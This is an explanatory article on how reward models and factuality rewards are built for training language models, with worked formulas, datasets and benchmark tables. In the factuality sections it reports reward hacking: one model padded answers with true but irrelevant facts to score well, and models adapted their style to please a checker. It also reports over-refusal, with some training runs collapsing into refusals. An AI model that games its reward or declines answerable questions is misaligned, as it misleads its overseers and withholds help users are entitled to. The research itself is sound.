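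Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, the same model of preferences that DPO relies on. It dates from 1952 and gives each answer a positive strength $p$ and assumes that the chance of people choosing an answer equals its share of the pair's combined strength:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{p_1}{p_1 + p_2}$$

With strengths of 3 and 1, people should choose the first answer 75% of the time. A reward model can output any number, including a negative one, so the next step is to write each strength as $e^{r}$, which is positive whatever the score $r$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_1}$ then gives

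$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Training looks for the scores that make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Taking the negative logarithm of that probability gives the loss for one comparison, in which people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$:

$$L(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the tactful reply a score of 1.2 and the blunt one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a judge will prefer the tactful reply. If the judge prefers the tactful reply, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the judge prefers the blunt one, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17.

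Training then raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, which is 0.31 in the first case. If both scores moved by exactly that amount, they would become 1.51 and 0.09, the prediction would rise to 81% and the loss would fall to 0.22. In practice, training adjusts the parameters $\phi$ that produce the scores, so each comparison also changes the scores of similar answers, which is how the model learns to score answers that no one has judged.

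A small layer added to the language model turns its internal representation of the last token into the score. When judges rank several answers to the same prompt, the resulting pairs repeat the same answers. Lambert explains that shuffling such pairs separately into the training data made InstructGPT's reward model overfit, so OpenAI averaged the loss over all the pairs from each prompt.

### What a score means

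The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change its predictions. Zero therefore has no special meaning, and a negative score doesn't mean that an answer is rude. Scores for different prompts aren't comparable either, because the judges only compared answers to the same prompt. A developer therefore can't treat a fixed score, such as 1, as "polite enough". Reinforcement learning can still use the scores, since it only requires a ranking of the answers to each prompt.

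The difference between two answers' scores reflects how consistently people choose one over the other, not how much better it is. If almost everyone notices that a reply lacks a greeting and chooses the other one, its score may be far lower even though the fault is minor. When training Llama 2, Meta tried to account for the strength of preferences by subtracting a margin from the score difference in the loss. If a judge rated two answers 5 and 2, the margin could be 3, and the reward model would have to separate their scores further to reach the same loss as without the margin. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 because the gains had diminished.

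The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that all the answers to a prompt lie on one scale. If people choose A over B 69% of the time and B over C 69% of the time, each pair differs in score by 0.8. A and C then differ by 1.6, so the model predicts that people will choose A over C 83% of the time. Real judgements may not fit this pattern. A reader might value warmth in one comparison and respect in the next, and no single set of scores can reproduce those choices exactly.

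### Choosing what people judge

A developer who wants a score for one property has to decide what to ask the judges. The table below gives an example of each main method. The comparisons come from InstructGPT, and their price is the one Raghavendra and colleagues cited. The size and agreement figures for attribute ratings come from two open NVIDIA datasets, *HelpSteer* (2023) and *HelpSteer2* (2024). The example of error marking by workers comes from *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023).

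| Method | What people label | Labels used | Agreement | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | The better of two answers | Rankings for 33,207 prompts | Same choice about 73% of the time | About $0.67 per comparison |
| Attribute ratings | Each answer on several scales | About 37,000 rated answers | Kappa of 0.39 to 0.72 | Up to five raters per answer |
| Marked errors | Faulty passages in an answer | About 2,800 answers | Higher than for comparisons | $1.65 per answer |
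| Rubric with an AI judge | Nothing, once the rubric exists | No human labels | Varies with the judge | About $0.001 per comparison with GPT-4o |

The simplest way to train a reward model to score politeness is to ask annotators which answer is more polite instead of which is better. The training loss stays the same. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that a narrower question can make the judgements easier to learn. Their reward model trained on workers' overall preferences between long answers to factual questions predicted 57.2% of choices correctly, when guessing would give 50%. Another, trained only on which answer left out less of the required information, reached 70.9%. But a score for one property ignores all the others, so developers usually need to combine it with other scores.

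Attribute ratings score several properties separately from the start. *HelpSteer*'s contractors rated every answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, following guidelines that defined each level of each scale. *HelpSteer2* measured agreement between raters with a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

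Agreement on helpfulness, measured by kappa, started at 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after the developers clarified the guidelines for difficult cases, such as how to rate an answer to an unclear prompt, and kept only the three closest ratings out of as many as five. They then removed the roughly 10% of samples whose remaining helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.791. Discarding ratings that disagree raises kappa automatically, so these figures don't show how much the clearer guidelines helped.

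Agreement on coherence was only 0.428, possibly because most of the answers were coherent, which would leave the raters little variation to agree about. Politeness ratings could have the same problem, since assistants are rarely rude.

A model can learn to produce these ratings itself. In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) used seven of the 13 attributes that volunteers had rated in the OpenAssistant dataset, including quality, humour and toxicity. They converted each rating to a whole number from 0 to 9 and trained a language model to write the ratings as text that might begin "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9". After training on 48,800 conversations, the model labelled another 348,600 that had no attribute ratings. Dong and colleagues argue that predicted ratings can be more consistent than the originals, because some people misread the instructions or rate more strictly than others.

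The assistant then learned, through supervised training instead of reinforcement learning, to write answers that matched a given set of ratings. A user could therefore ask for high quality with low toxicity and choose how much humour to include. This works because each rating level has a fixed meaning, whereas a Bradley–Terry score has meaning only relative to another answer's score.

### Scoring each sentence

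A single score for a long answer doesn't show which parts are good or bad. Wu and colleagues therefore had workers mark three kinds of error: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent phrases; facts that the supplied passages didn't support; and missing information. Two workers marked each answer in a sample of 300. They rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on which sentences contained a factual error. So the researchers trained a reward model to judge factual errors sentence by sentence, and it was right 77.8% of the time.

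Marking one answer took about six minutes and cost $1.65, so marking 2,800 answers costs about $4,600. Comparing four answers to the same question, which gives six pairs, took about as long and also cost $1.65. Writing an answer from scratch took about 15 minutes.

The benefit of scoring each sentence was clearest in a separate test on toxicity, where an existing classifier supplied the reward, so no new labels were needed. After each sentence, GPT-2 received a reward equal to the drop in the toxicity score of the text so far. For instance, a sentence that raised the score from 0.1 to 0.4 received a reward of −0.3. The most toxic of four continuations for each prompt had an average score of 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with one reward for the whole text, and 0.081 after training with a reward for each sentence. The same classifier supplied the reward and scored the test, so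 the result shows that training was more efficient, but not that readers would notice as large a difference.

In the question-answering test, workers preferred a model trained on the marked errors to one trained on overall preferences in 30.5% of cases, preferred the second model in 24.5%, and called the rest ties. The advantage is small, but the second model had been trained on exactly this kind of preference.

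### Rubrics and AI judges

A language model can also act as the judge. Developers give it a written principle or a rubric (a list of criteria), and it compares answers or scores each one. Lambert prints a widely used prompt with instructions to compare two answers for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, explain the comparison and then name a winner. The judge is also supposed to ignore the answers' length and order, although an instruction alone doesn't guarantee that it will.

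A rubric works best when it breaks a vague property into questions with fairly clear answers. For the reply to the job applicant, the three questions might be whether the message states the decision plainly, whether it acknowledges the applicant's effort and whether it avoids criticising them personally. If the judge answers yes to two of the three, the score is 0.67. Dash and colleagues' checklist reward works in much the same way.

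Even a rubric leaves part of the property undefined. The judge classifies language as personal criticism based on what it learned in training. But a rubric is easier to inspect and correct than a set of comparisons. If a developer finds the judge rewarding flattery, they can address it immediately by adding a criterion, while a Bradley–Terry reward model would need new comparisons and further training.

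AI judges also cost about 1/600 as much as people at the prices in the table. Lambert says many developers now use them instead of reward models to create and apply preference data. Human labels are still useful for checking AI judges, especially for politeness.

### What reward models learn instead

Training a reward model reinforces any feature that helps predict people's choices, whether or not that feature influenced the choices. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) examines which features reward models rely on. It uses two collections of conversations in which users judged the answers to their own prompts. PRISM has 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 users, with answers from 21 models. The part of COMMUNITY used in the paper has 137,000 pairs from about 770 users in India and the United States, with all answers from one model.

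For each collection, the researchers trained the same small reward model 25 times, starting from Llama 3.2 1B. They included each pair in the training data for 20 of these runs and left it out of the other five, so they could compare how well the model predicted a user's choice with and without training on that pair.

They also measured 84 features of every answer, including its length, emotions, politeness and speech acts such as thanking or apologising. They used a small neural network to predict how well the reward model would do on each pair, based on the differences between the two answers and information about the users. They then estimated how much each group of features contributed to these predictions. The table shows the average size of the contributions for pairs that the reward model hadn't seen.

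| Feature group | PRISM | COMMUNITY |
|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote each answer | 0.44 | one model only |
| Length and complexity | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Complying, refusing, hedging and similar behaviour | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Emotions | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Speech acts | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Strength of the users' preference | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Characteristics of the user | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Politeness | 0.05 | 0.07 |
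| Sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.02 |

In PRISM, users tended to prefer answers from certain models, and the reward models apparently learned to recognise those models' style. The reward models did much worse on unseen pairs in which the user had preferred a less popular model's answer. This shortcut is useless once the policy writes all the answers.

The reward models also favoured longer and more complex answers, even when the user wanted a short one. When people chose a brief reply, sometimes a single word, the reward models often predicted that choice only if they had trained on that pair. The same was true when people chose a refusal, because the reward models generally favoured answers that complied. In COMMUNITY, the pairs that the reward models got wrong even after training on them were especially likely to differ in formatting, such as bullet points versus continuous prose.

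Politeness had a small effect in the expected direction. In COMMUNITY, the reward models did better on unseen pairs when the preferred answer was the more polite one. These users judged the answers as a whole, and models already trained as assistants probably differed too little in politeness for it to decide many choices. The small effect therefore doesn't show that reward models can't learn politeness.

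The effects of speech acts can be misleading. In PRISM, the reward models did worse when the preferred answer opened with an apology. This may have more to do with refusals than with manners, since many refusals begin with "I'm sorry". In COMMUNITY, where the two answers in a pair almost never differed in whether they refused, apologies had much less effect. A developer who saw only the PRISM result might wrongly conclude that users dislike apologies.

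These reward models showed little sign of favouring a confident tone. The two answers differed in hedging in more than a quarter of the pairs in each collection, but that difference contributed only 0.01 in PRISM and 0.03 in COMMUNITY. The answers differed in their use of very definite wording in about 1% of pairs or fewer, too few to support a firm conclusion. People may still reward confidence in other settings, particularly when they can't check the facts.

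The reward models correctly predicted 63% of users' choices in PRISM and 69% in COMMUNITY. Some of the errors may reflect real differences between users. The researchers trained the models for three passes through the data to study memorisation, but accuracy was best after one pass, at 65% and 72%. Ordinary reward models may therefore memorise less. A smaller version of the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results. The method finds associations and can't prove that a feature caused a particular score.

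More detailed labels don't remove shortcuts entirely. Wu and colleagues' factuality model often made mistakes when a sentence paraphrased the source instead of copying it, so it may have relied partly on matching words. Developers can make some shortcuts less useful by pairing answers of similar length from the same model, and by including cases where the shorter or plainer answer is better. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing reward models on users or models absent from the training data, because shortcuts specific to a dataset will fail there.

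### How accurate current reward models are

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. On most of the test, the reward model must score the one good answer higher than three bad ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The table shows scores for two of the strongest specialised models and two general-purpose models acting as judges.

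| Model | Average | Factuality | Exact instructions | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 84.1% | 84.6% | 66.3% | 77.6% | 96.7% |
| LMUnit 72B (judge) | 82.1% | 87.2% | 54.4% | 72.7% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 79.5% | 75.5% | 61.9% | 89.8% | 88.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 76.5% | 82.7% | 41.9% | 74.9% | 89.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 date from 2025, and current models would probably be better judges. But the results show that a small reward model trained to judge responses could beat much larger general models on average, and that a model that was good at mathematics was also better at judging it. Malik and colleagues found the same link between mathematical ability and judgment in reward models they trained. Those built on Qwen 2.5 7B, which is strong in mathematics, judged mathematics better than those built on 70-billion-parameter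 Llama models. The choice of base model may also matter for factuality when the reward model has no access to sources.

The factuality score needs some caution. The researchers got some of the wrong answers by telling models to insert subtle errors. They labelled an answer accurate or inaccurate only when two language models agreed, so the test leaves out many of the cases that are hardest to judge. The test has no section on politeness.

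A high benchmark score also doesn't guarantee that a reward model will train a policy well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to prompts from other tests, and the quality of the picks correlated strongly with the models' benchmark scores (0.87). The link was much weaker when they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Reward models that scored between 49.8% and 68.5% produced similarly good policies, provided they suited the policy. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different model family than the policy or had learned from a different kind of prompt. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own model.

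Researchers still use the benchmark to improve AI judges. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) gives judges a written guide to evaluating answers, called a "skill", developed on 500 of the cases and tested on another 1,263. It also sorts the mistakes that judges make with rubrics and separates those with other causes. That distinction is useful because rewriting a rubric won't help a judge that lacks the necessary knowledge.

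### When the judges disagree

Fitting one score to many people's judgements can hide disagreement among them. Suppose 60% of readers prefer a direct reply and 40% prefer a more deferential one. The best-fitting score difference is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. It would be the same if every reader were nearly indifferent and chose the direct reply 60% of the time, so the reward model can't distinguish readers who disagree with each other from readers who are each unsure.

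The readers' disagreement survives as a small difference in score, but how strongly the policy favours the majority's choice also depends on the KL penalty. If the reference model gives the two replies equally often and $\beta$ is 1, the best policy gives the direct one 60% of the time, which matches the readers' preferences. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the odds of 1.5 to 1 are raised to the tenth power, becoming about 58 to 1, and the best policy gives the direct reply 98% of the time. InstructGPT used a $\beta$ of 0.02, at which the minority's choice would almost disappear if training reached the optimum.

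Much disagreement may also come from vague questions or careless work. *HelpSteer2* reports that its guidelines left difficult cases unclear, and Wu and colleagues' workers agreed more when they looked for specific errors than when they chose the better answer overall. This is a good reason to clarify the task before collecting more labels, but a weaker reason to discard the samples on which people still disagree, because some may reflect real differences in taste.

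The reply is stronger for factuality, since evidence can often show that one side is wrong. With politeness, two readers can disagree about whether using a first name is friendly or presumptuous without either being wrong. An average score then mostly reflects the view held by more of the judges. The COMMUNITY results show a related risk, because the reward models predicted choices much less well for users with no more than a secondary education when those users were absent from the training data. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or choice of topics, but almost all of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment, so the cause is unclear.

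Developers can also let users choose the level of formality or humour, as SteerLM does, instead of fixing one level for everyone. This works only for properties the developers have labelled. For other properties, it helps to keep each judge's answers separate and check the reward model's accuracy for different groups, since a good average can hide poor results for a minority.

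## How is factuality turned into a reward?

Developers can reward factuality by checking an answer claim by claim. A program splits the answer into short statements, looks for evidence about each one, and combines the results into a score. Combining them is hard because a model can avoid mistakes by saying very little. Researchers have designed several rewards to prevent this and report large gains. However, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) found almost no significant improvement when five factuality methods were used to train the same starting model, although the training budgets were smaller than in the original studies.

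### Why ordinary comparisons are a poor guide to truth

To compare the accuracy of two answers, a judge has to look up their claims, and a long answer may contain 30 or more. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of $4 for checking one answer by hand. Checking both answers in a pair would therefore cost $8, about twelve times the $0.67 price of an ordinary comparison. Judges who don't check the claims may be swayed by an answer's length or confident tone.

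In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B on human-written demonstrations, then on comparisons of how well answers followed instructions, with the tuned model scoring its own answers. This second stage raised the average number of true claims in a biography from 21.1 to 24.6, but also raised the number of false ones from 26.8 to 35.0. On more general factual requests, the share of true claims rose slightly, but the longer answers still contained more false claims.

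A reward for general quality can also make answers less factual. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, had a language model rate Qwen3 8B's answers from 0 to 10 and used the ratings as the reward. The share of false claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1.

### Scoring each claim

Most later rewards build on the method in *FActScore* (2023). Suppose a model writes that Marie Curie was a physicist, was born in Warsaw, and won two Nobel Prizes, both in physics. First, a language model splits the answer into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. Here there are four. A search then finds relevant passages in a chosen source, such as Wikipedia, and a model marks each statement as supported or unsupported. Curie's second prize was in chemistry,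 so three of the four statements pass and the answer scores 0.75. In symbols, the score of an answer $y$ is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

where $A_y$ is the set of claims in the answer, $C$ is the source, and the bracketed term is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other.

*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists the simplifying assumptions behind the score: no one would dispute whether the source supports a claim, information in the source does not conflict or overlap, and every claim counts equally. A wrong middle name therefore lowers a biography's score as much as falsely saying the person committed a crime. A true claim also counts as unsupported if the source omits it.

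*FActScore* measures precision, the share of an answer's claims that are supported, and leaves out prompts that the model declines to answer. VeriScore, a method from 2024, adds a measure of coverage. It extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, and it searches the web instead of a fixed source. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, give its formulas. If $S$ of an answer's $T$ claims are supported, and a good answer should contain about $K$ correct claims, then

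$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is precision, $R$ is recall, and $F_1$ is high only when both are high.

The choice of score can change which answer gets the higher reward. For a question that calls for ten facts, suppose answer A makes ten claims, eight of them true, and answer B makes two claims, both true. Precision is 0.8 for A and 1 for B, so a reward based on precision is higher for B. Recall is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, which gives an $F_1$ of 0.80 for A and 0.33 for B, so a reward based on $F_1$ is higher for A. An all-or-nothing reward, given only to answers without a mistake, would go to B.

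No single score suits every purpose, since someone checking a drug dose may be better off with B and a student who wants an overview may be better off with A. The $F_1$ score also doesn't account for which facts an answer gives. $K$, often the median number of claims in answers to similar questions, only sets how many are needed, so eight true facts about the wrong subject would score as well as eight about the right one.

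### Comparisons built from claim scores

An early way to train on these scores was to turn them into comparisons. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) automatically scored the claims in a model's answers and, in each pair of answers, preferred the one with the higher average score. DPO could then train the model on these pairs without human labels.

Their 2023 preprint describes scoring a claim either by checking it against a reference text or by using the model's own confidence. The second method needs no reference text but can't catch mistakes the model makes confidently. Their 7-billion-parameter model had a factual error rate 53% lower than that of Llama 2's chat version on biographies and 50% lower on medical questions. Lin, Gao and colleagues point out that this work trained and tested models on one narrow task at a time and didn't measure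 whether they still followed other instructions well.

Training on comparisons between whole answers can also reward false sentences in the preferred answer and penalize true ones in the rejected answer. *Mask-DPO* (2025) labels each sentence as correct or incorrect, then trains only on the correct sentences in the preferred answer and the incorrect ones in the rejected answer.

### FLAME: factuality in both stages

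FLAME was the fullest early attempt to build factuality into both instruction tuning and preference training. Lin, Gao and colleagues first had the base model Llama 2 7B write biographies, and giving it retrieved documents raised its FActScore from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then trained the model to imitate these more accurate biographies without the documents, and it scored only 35.7%. When they instead trained it on biographies it had written without documents, it scored 37.9%.

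Training on comparisons made the difference much larger. The score fell to 23.5% when the document-based biographies were the preferred answers and the model's own were the rejected ones. It rose to 41.6% when the model wrote both answers and FActScore picked the better one. This fits the evidence that training on unfamiliar facts can teach a model to make things up.

The full method therefore relies on what the model already knows. The first stage used 3,200 instructions from OpenAssistant. A language model sorted them into those that called for a factual answer, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, and those that did not, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. The researchers kept the human-written answers for the non-factual requests. For the factual ones, they showed the base model five similar demonstrations and trained on the ten answers it then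 wrote for each instruction.

In the second stage, the tuned model wrote several answers to each of a larger set of instructions and rated how well each answer followed the instruction. The researchers used these ratings to pair better answers with worse ones. For factual instructions, a separate checker measured the share of true claims in each answer, and the answers with the highest and lowest shares formed another pair. The researchers discarded these factuality pairs when the two answers differed too much in how well they followed the instruction. They then used DPO to train the model on both kinds of pairs together.

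| Training of Llama 2 70B | FActScore on biographies | True and false claims | Win rate over standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, five examples in the prompt | 53.1% | 15.3 and 13.5 | not tested |
| Human-written demonstrations | 44.7% | 21.1 and 26.8 | 27.1% |
| The same, then ordinary comparisons (standard training) | 42.3% | 24.6 and 35.0 | 50.0% |
| The same, then factuality comparisons only | 47.1% | 19.8 and 23.9 | 40.8% |
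| FLAME, first stage | 49.5% | 19.9 and 19.5 | 29.1% |
| FLAME, both stages | 47.9% | 25.9 and 28.5 | 51.2% |

After training on human-written demonstrations, the model made about 48 claims per biography instead of 29, and a smaller share of them were true. FLAME lost less accuracy than standard training, scoring 5.6 points higher without becoming less helpful, but it was still less precise than the base model.

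Amatya and colleagues repeated the experiment at the same size. Their model reached a FActScore of 54.2%, higher than the published result, but its win rate over standard training was 37.7%, below the published 51.2%. They had to use different reward models and a different judge, which may account for some of the difference.

### Precision, detail and relevance

Online training creates a further problem because the policy keeps producing new answers and the reward reinforces any trick that scores well. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw this in early experiments for work first released in August 2025. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one model said that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well on precision and detail but contained almost nothing about Wildes.

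Their reward therefore has three parts:

$$r = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu W$$

The first part is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, and the logarithm means each further true claim adds less than the one before. $W$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

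Answer A scores 8/11, or 0.73, on the first part, while B scores 2/3, or 0.67. The reward looks like plain precision, but the added 1 makes it favour the longer answer in this case.

The researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on its own most accurate answers to about 3,000 prompts, then used online reinforcement learning on another 4,000. The table shows averages over six tests.

| Training | Precision | True claims per answer | Win rate over starting model |
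|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Offline comparisons (DPO) | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Online, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Online, precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Online, precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| Online, all three, $\lambda$ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| Online, all three, $\lambda$ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

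Rewarding detail as well as precision raised both factual measures but gave the lowest win rate in the table. The model had learned to add general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Adding a relevance term largely solved this but slightly lowered precision. The researchers' main model uses only the precision and relevance rewards.

### All or nothing

Chen, Asai and colleagues use a simpler reward of either 1 or 0. Before training, they store up to ten web pages for each prompt. During training, a program selects the eight most relevant passages, and Qwen3 32B compares them with the whole answer. The reward is 0 if this model finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. The answer "I don't know" therefore gets 1, but so does an answer whose only errors are made-up details that the passages don't mention.

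Such a reward puts long answers at a disadvantage. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being true, an answer with two claims has an 81% chance of containing no mistakes. That chance falls to 35% with ten claims and 4% with 30. Qwen3 8B's biographies did become much shorter, falling from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so most of what the model dropped was false.

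The table compares rewards for the same model. The last column is a win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness.

| Training of Qwen3 8B | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| DPO on factuality comparisons | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0% |
| Reward for general quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
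| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

On short questions, the model improved by declining to answer. On PopQA, a test that includes many obscure facts, the trained model declined 55.2% of the questions, and accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Correct answers fell only from about 20% of all questions to 18%. When told to guess, the original and trained models were almost equally accurate, so the training hadn't erased the model's knowledge.

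This reward alone gives the model no incentive to answer, because declining always gets a reward of 1, while an answer with probability $p$ of being right gets $p$ on average. The model keeps answering mainly because of the KL penalty. In one test with a penalty weight of 0.001, the model learned to write brief, uninformative answers. Raising the weight to 0.003 prevented this.

Giving less credit for declining doesn't remove the risk that a model learns to refuse too often. KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering earns more on average than declining only if the probability of being correct, $p$, is above two thirds. Amatya and colleagues retrained several methods, including KnowRL, and their KnowRL runs collapsed into refusals whenever they skipped the initial supervised stage or used the learning rate in the released code.

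Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that an all-or-nothing reward is hard to exploit because it gives no partial credit for changes in style. Their other tests partly support this. When the same checker rated factuality from 0 to 10, the model learned to write in styles that the checker rated higher. But making the score binary wasn't enough, since rewarding any answer with a VeriScore above 0.5 also made answers less helpful. Checking the answer as a whole seems to matter too.

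### Listing what an answer should cover

A list of facts that an answer should include is a more precise target than a number such as $K$. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, build this list from facts the base model can already produce. The base model answers each question eight times, and a checker compares the claims in its answers with Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and minor details, form the list. The researchers also use the supported and refuted claims to train a small reward model that estimates whether a claim is true without looking it up.

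The factual part of the reward is a weighted average of three scores. The first is the share of checklist facts that the answer states correctly. The second is the same share, counting only the checklist facts the answer addresses. The third is the average truth score of all the answer's claims. The preferred weights are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, respectively.

Suppose the checklist consists of the ten wanted facts, A gets eight right and contradicts the other two, and the small reward model makes no mistakes. A then scores 0.8 on all three measures and 0.8 overall. B scores 0.2, 1 and 1, and its weighted average is also 0.8. A small change to the weights in either direction would therefore decide which answer training favours.

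The experiments with Qwen2.5 14B show the same sensitivity to how the scores are weighted. Using only the truth score raised FActScore from 46.8% to 69.6% but cut recall on another test, LongWiki, from 0.66 to 0.37. Using only the two checklist scores kept recall at 0.68 but raised FActScore only to 48.8%. The preferred weights raised FActScore to 61.2%, also with a recall of 0.68. Because the checklist contains only facts the base model has already stated, it doesn't push the model towards unfamiliar ones, but it also can't show that an answer is missing something important that the base model never mentioned.

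Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, avoid that limit by having other language models write a rubric for each question. Two models independently list what a good answer should contain, and a third merges the lists into required and optional points. Required points are worth up to 0.8 of the coverage score $C$, and optional ones add up to 0.2 once the answer covers everything required. The full reward is

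$$r = 0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1\,W$$

where $G$ is 1 only if every factual sentence has support, and $W$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the starting model's.

The researchers describe this as a soft combination, but it still rewards B more. If the ten facts are all required points, $C$ is 0.64 for A and 0.16 for B. Even if the judge prefers A, but not B, to the starting model's answer, A earns 0.36 and B earns 0.56. No answer with an unsupported sentence can earn more than 0.5, however much it covers. Coverage probably matters most when every sampled answer has an unsupported sentence. That should be common, since only 21.4% of the starting model's answers had none.

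| Reward for Qwen3 4B | Answers fully supported | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences per answer | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Support, detail and relevance | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 20.6% |
| Support, rubric and relevance | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |
| Rubric only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 37.6% |

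Rewarding support alone made the model safer on factual questions but worse at creative writing, which wasn't part of the training. The combined reward improved both, though its gain in support was modest. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model showed much the same pattern. In early runs with the support-only reward, its answers became much shorter within a few training steps, so the researchers added a penalty for very short answers.

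Support improved most when the model had a document to work from. When Qwen3 4B wrote biographies from memory, fewer than 1% were fully supported, whichever of these rewards it was trained with. A reward can more easily teach a model to stay close to a text than make up for missing knowledge.

### When training rewards only the final answer

Reasoning models are often less factual than their non-reasoning counterparts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that evidence supported 55.0% of DeepSeek V3's claims in long answers but only 44.7% of those from DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model built from it. The figures were 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B and 38.3% for its reasoning counterpart, QwQ 32B.

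*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) found a similar difference in six pairs of models and attributes it to reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer. However, four of the six reasoning models had learned by imitating R1's written reasoning and had not gone through large-scale reinforcement learning themselves. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that this style of reasoning model has a problem than that reinforcement learning causes it.

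Their explanation is partly mathematical. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model is right with probability $p$. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, wrong answers then produce no update. If every right answer produces an update of the same size, the standard deviation of the updates divided by their average is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. When $p$ is 1%, this ratio is about 10, so training on hard questions is erratic. A model that always gives the same wrong answer never gets a reward, so it learns nothing.

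This is a better explanation for why such a model might fail to improve than for why it would get worse. Li and Ng add that training has to keep the model's choices fairly random so that it can find right answers, but this randomness also makes false answers more likely. False statements in the reasoning also don't lower the reward when the final answer is correct.

Their remedy is to check every sentence of the reasoning against supplied evidence. A supported sentence scores 1, a contradicted one −1, and any other 0. The average score is combined with the reward for the final answer. Training also reverses its usual adjustment for sentences whose accuracy doesn't match the overall result, so a true sentence becomes more likely even in an answer that scored badly. *FARCA* (2026) also assigns credit to separate parts of the reasoning. It improved on the strongest earlier factuality method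 by an average of 1.75 points with one 3-billion-parameter model and 2.21 with another.

Luo and colleagues use similar checks without a reward. They label each step of a model's reasoning by how many of its claims have support, then have GPT-5 rewrite the final answer to remove or soften anything that depends on unreliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. The model then learns through supervised training to write both the labels and the more careful answer, so it can still explore an uncertain idea without presenting it as fact.

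On five tests, this raised Qwen3 8B's average VeriScore $F_1$ from 65.6 to 69.1. In a further stage, the model generated answers and learned from a stronger model's predictions on them, which raised the average to 70.6. VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the test scores, so some of the gain may come from fitting VeriScore.

### What checking costs and where it goes wrong

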